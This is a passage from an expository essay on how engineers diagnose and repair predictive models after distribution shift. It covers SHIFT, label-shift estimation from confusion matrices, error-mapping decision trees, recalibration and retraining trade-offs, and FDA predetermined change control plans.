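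Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. In one test, they trained a model without education as an input to predict who in West Virginia had a job, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed about three-quarters of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When the researchers added education as an input and refitted the model on West Virginia's data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

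In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method attributed nearly all of the loss to kinds of people who were rare or absent in training. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a third test, older people were in the training data but under-represented, and giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

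The method indicated a suitable type of repair each time, but an analyst would have had to identify education as the missing input. The method also applies only to measures that average over individual cases, such as the error rate, so it can't break down a fall in the AUROC, which compares pairs of cases.

Images have no inputs like age to compare, so Cai and colleagues compared old and new satellite photographs by their activations in one of the last layers of the network that classifies them. They wanted to know why a popular technique for coping with domain shift, which trains a network to represent old and new images alike, had not helped. The technique had reduced the loss from the changed mix of images from 7.4 points to 1.7, but raised the loss from the changed relation between images and labels from about zero to 5.3. This test did look inside the model, which may be hard to avoid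 with images.

### Tracing a fault to one input

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that engineers can trace a fault without looking inside the model. Its method, SHIFT, has two rounds of statistical tests. The first round tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount in any sizeable group of cases because of a change in the mix of cases or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The second tests whether a change in one or a few inputs could explain the fall. An input remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out.

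Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model uses boosted trees and 27 inputs. Its developers had trained it at an academic hospital, and Singh and colleagues tested it at a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients.

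The number of emergency-department visits was the main suspected cause of both the change in the mix and the change in the relation. When the same input is suspected in both, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this difference, the tests no longer found a group with a significant loss from the change in the mix.

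This is direct evidence against the claim that tracing such a fault requires a readable model, but it is one case, and the comparison is between two hospitals rather than within one hospital over time. Singh and colleagues do not report how long the search took or whether a simple comparison of visit counts would have found the same fault.

SHIFT also needs many outcomes. The readmission study used 6,515 patients from the new hospital. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected a changed relation in a small group only 56% of the time, though two established tests did worse, at 26% and 6%. With little data, many inputs may also remain possible causes because nothing has ruled them out.

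### Estimating a new outcome frequency before the outcomes arrive

Under label shift, a model's owner does not have to wait for outcomes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often a model gives each prediction for each true outcome. For example, if each disease's symptoms stay the same, these rates do too, so any change in the model's predictions must come from a change in how common the diseases are.

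Suppose a model flags 80% of visitors who have flu and 10% of those who don't. If π is the share with flu, the share it flags is 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π). In autumn, π is 5% and the model flags 13.5% of visitors. In winter it flags 24%, so

π = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The clinic now knows that 20% of visitors have flu, without testing anyone. It can use Bayes' theorem to correct each prediction, as in the earlier example where a visitor's chance of flu rose from 30% to 67%.

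With more than two outcomes, the clinic solves the same kind of equation in matrix form. If C is the matrix of joint frequencies of predictions and true outcomes in the old data, and μ is the vector of prediction frequencies in the new data, then w = C⁻¹μ gives the ratio of new to old frequency for each outcome. This works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as it responds differently to different outcomes and the training data include every outcome.

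A weak model makes the estimate unstable. If it flagged 30% of flu patients and 25% of the others, the denominator would be 0.05 instead of 0.70. A one-point error in the share of flagged visitors would then change the estimate by 20 points instead of 1.4. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) gives the same warning about small errors in the confusion matrix.

Worse, the method gives a confident answer even when its assumption is false. Suppose flu is still at 5%, but a faulty thermometer makes the model flag 21% of healthy visitors instead of 10%. The model again flags 24% of all visitors, so the clinic concludes that it has an epidemic and raises everyone's predicted risk, which causes even more false alarms.

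*RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods for such situations, found that correcting for label shift consistently helped even when the inputs for each outcome had changed somewhat. How well the methods estimated the new frequencies depended on how those inputs had changed. The methods can also miss a change entirely, for example when flu rises among children and falls equally among adults, so its overall frequency stays at 5%. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a model that estimates the new frequency within each group from unlabelled data. In a case study of hospital records, the model classified cases more accurately than existing methods, but its user has to specify which inputs define the groups.

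### Mapping where a model fails

Another approach is to learn which cases an opaque model gets wrong and watch for more of them. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, do this with a decision tree:

1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes.
2. Label each case 0 if the model was right and 1 if it was wrong.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these new labels, and mark the leaves in which the model is less accurate than it is overall.
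4. Count how many new cases fall into the marked leaves, and retrain the model if their share has grown enough.

On census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 was right 87.8% of the time. The tree showed that it was right for only 40% of people who were not living with a spouse and worked more than 84 hours a week. When a batch of new data contained more people from groups like this one, the model's accuracy fell to 79.3%. When a batch contained fewer, accuracy rose slightly, although an ordinary drift alarm might have gone off in both cases.

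In the age example, the tree would mark old patients, because the model's error is 20% among them and 12% overall. When their share rises from 20% to 50%, the hospital can see this at once and expect an error of 15%, but the actual error is 25%. The estimate is too low because the method covers only covariate shift, so it still uses the 20% error rate for old patients. Dong and colleagues suggest retraining when the share has grown enough to lower performance by about 10%. The expected accuracy falls only from 88% to 85%, so the hospital would not retrain the model.

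A fuller version of the method labels a random 20% of each new batch and updates the tree, which could reveal the higher error. That requires experts who can supply correct outcomes quickly, which is possible for a photograph but not for a loan that has yet to be repaid.

The tree is itself an interpretable model. Engineers read it to learn where the opaque model fails, and they can check those findings against outcomes without assuming that the tree imitates the opaque model's reasoning.

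### Describing how two datasets differ

A drift alarm may show only that the data have changed. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue in *What is different between these datasets?* that this is not enough to act on, and offer several ways to describe the change in terms people understand. One picks out typical examples, or prototypes, and can show that the new dataset has fewer cases like a particular prototype. Another, for text, uses a language model to help describe the datasets by readable attributes.

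A third method looks for the cases that make an input matter more in one dataset than in the other. It measures each input's importance across many decision trees that predict about equally well, then determines which cases an analyst would have to remove to make the importances similar in both datasets. Unlike comparing prototypes, this method requires outcome data.

These methods could help the owner of an opaque image model. If a hospital bought new X-ray machines, comparing typical old and new images might show an unfamiliar border or brightness, even if the owner did not already suspect the machines. Unlike explanation shift, however, such a comparison does not show whether the deployed model responds to the difference. Rudin helped develop the toolbox, which suggests that she doesn't see reading a model as a substitute for examining data.

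### Recalibrating and retraining

The easiest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the model's output without changing the model. The owner fits two numbers, the intercept and slope of Kopanitsa's calibration regression, to recent cases and uses them to correct each new prediction.

With System A's later values of −0.36 and 0.71, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% would get a corrected risk of 65%. Every patient's score goes through the same formula, so the ranking stays the same and the correction could not have restored the system's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82. It also would not suit the age example, where only old patients need a correction, unless the hospital fitted a separate one for them.

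Retraining can change how a model ranks cases, but it needs more data. Citing earlier comparisons, Davis and colleagues warn in their 2022 commentary that retraining discards what the old model had learned, can fit noise, and may do no better than recalibration. The risk is greatest for small hospitals, because a complex model retrained on few patients can become unstable.

An owner can retrain a model on a schedule or wait for a trigger. According to Davis and colleagues, the developers of a surgical risk calculator used by many American hospitals update it twice a year and show users a message each time. Scheduled retraining is simple to run, but it wastes effort if nothing has changed and responds slowly to changes that do occur.

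Dong and colleagues tested a selective retraining trigger on 100 batches from each of three datasets. It needed 12 to 23% as many expert labels as six other drift triggers and 6.5 to 20% as much retraining time, with similar accuracy. In a separate test with 50 harmless and 50 harmful batches, it classified 98% correctly, while two of the standard tests did no better than chance. The labels came from the datasets, so the experiments did not include labeling delays or expert mistakes. They also did not compare the trigger with a fixed retraining schedule.

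Singh and colleagues compared retraining a whole model with a narrower repair. When a neural network that predicted who had public health insurance in Nebraska did worse in Louisiana, they used SHIFT to trace the drop in performance to demographic inputs and a particular group. The table lists their results alongside those from Cai and colleagues' census tests.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After |
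|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing input (education) | Accuracy | 61% | 70% |
| Collect data on missing age groups | Accuracy | 66% | 73% |
| Reweight existing data by age | Accuracy | 69% | 80% |
| Retrain the insurance model on all inputs | AUROC | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Retrain it only for the affected group and inputs | AUROC | 0.692 | 0.748 |

The confidence intervals for the last two repairs overlap, but full retraining seemed to damage the model for one group. The model's AUROC for that group was 0.42 after full retraining and 0.66 after the narrower repair. Both figures are very uncertain, and Singh and colleagues picked out this group because full retraining had done badly there. Still, an owner who checked only the overall AUROC would have seen an improvement and missed the poor result for this group.

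### When outcomes arrive late

Most of these methods need outcomes, and retraining needs the most. Suppose a lender retrains its model every 1 January and 1 July on the last two years of loans with known outcomes, and each outcome takes six months to learn. On 1 January, just after a retraining, a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. In July, the newest known outcomes come from loans made before the recession, so the retrained model doesn't reflect it. The following January, a quarter of the training loans come from the recession. For applicants whose risk has risen from 20% to 33%, the retrained model would estimate about 23%.

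The lender could do better by recalibrating to recession loans alone, which takes far fewer cases because it fits only two numbers. From August it would have a month of these loans. It could also respond to the economic news by raising every prediction by a guessed amount. Adding ln 2 to an opaque model's log-odds has exactly the same effect as adding it to the constant in a readable score. Late outcomes are therefore a serious problem for this approach, but they are not a reason to prefer interpretable models, at least when the shift affects everyone alike.

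### When the inputs are broken

Retraining on corrupted data is more dangerous, because the retrained model can pass the usual tests. Suppose 10% of the streaming service's subscribers listen to nothing and 60% of them leave, while only 5% of the other subscribers leave. Then a database fault records zero listening for 30% of the active subscribers. These wrongly recorded subscribers make up 27% of all subscribers, so 37% now have a recorded zero, and the share of that group who leave falls from 60% to about 20% (7.35 of every 37).

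A model retrained on these data learns to associate a recorded zero with a 20% risk. While the fault lasts, this is correct and the model looks well calibrated, but the service cannot tell which of the people with recorded zeros are about to leave. Once an engineer repairs the database, a recorded zero again indicates a 60% risk, which the model underestimates by two-thirds.

Supporters of testing recognize the need for diagnosis. Yousef and colleagues say that retraining should follow an investigation of the root cause, and Davis and colleagues recommend a technical correction when a system update breaks the link to an input. The emergency-visit case shows that such an investigation can succeed without a readable model. The defensible version of the rival view is therefore that diagnosis is necessary but doesn't require understanding the model's calculation.

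### When the model changes its own outcomes

In the early-warning example, treatment after an alert halved patients' risk from 40% to 20%, so recalibrating the model could stop the alerts they needed. Davis and colleagues warn that updates may remove useful signals in this way. If the model alerts only above 30%, lowering these patients' predicted risk to 20% stops their alerts. Without treatment, 40% deteriorate, so the next recalibration raises their predicted risk to 40% and the alerts return. The hospital could keep alternating between good and bad care even though each update matched the latest data.

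Reading a model can help here. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data had the same cause, since intensive treatment had made asthmatic patients look safe. The rule was accurate on the hospital's records, so testing the model on more such records would have confirmed it. Doctors recognised the problem because they could see the rule and knew how hospitals treated asthma.

A supporter of testing could reply that the hospital chose the wrong test. Yousef and colleagues distinguish silent trials, in which a model runs without showing its output to clinicians, from trials that measure what happens when clinicians use it. In a silent trial, the model's alerts would not affect outcomes, but the treatment that asthmatic patients already receive still would. A trial in which the model influenced admissions could reveal the harm, but some patients might suffer it first. This seems to be the case where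 leaving a model opaque is hardest to defend, because a person who reads the rule can object before anyone is at risk.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Repeated retraining can also require repeated regulatory review, because a significant change to software that counts as a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

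In final guidance first issued in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance the new version must reach, and how the manufacturer will release it. Changes can be automatic or manual, and a plan can allow different versions at different hospitals. The device must keep its intended use.

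A manufacturer could therefore obtain approval to retrain an opaque X-ray model on images from new scanners, provided that each version met a stated level of accuracy on a separate test set. The FDA does not require the manufacturer to replace the model with an interpretable one, which fits the view that performance tests are enough.

But the manufacturer has to specify the changes before it needs them. A plan for retraining on new scanners does not cover an unexpected fault that calls for a different input or kind of model. A plan also does not give customers the right to make changes themselves. Davis and colleagues note that licences for proprietary models may forbid a hospital even to recalibrate them, so a hospital that has found the fault and knows how to correct it may still have to wait for the vendor.
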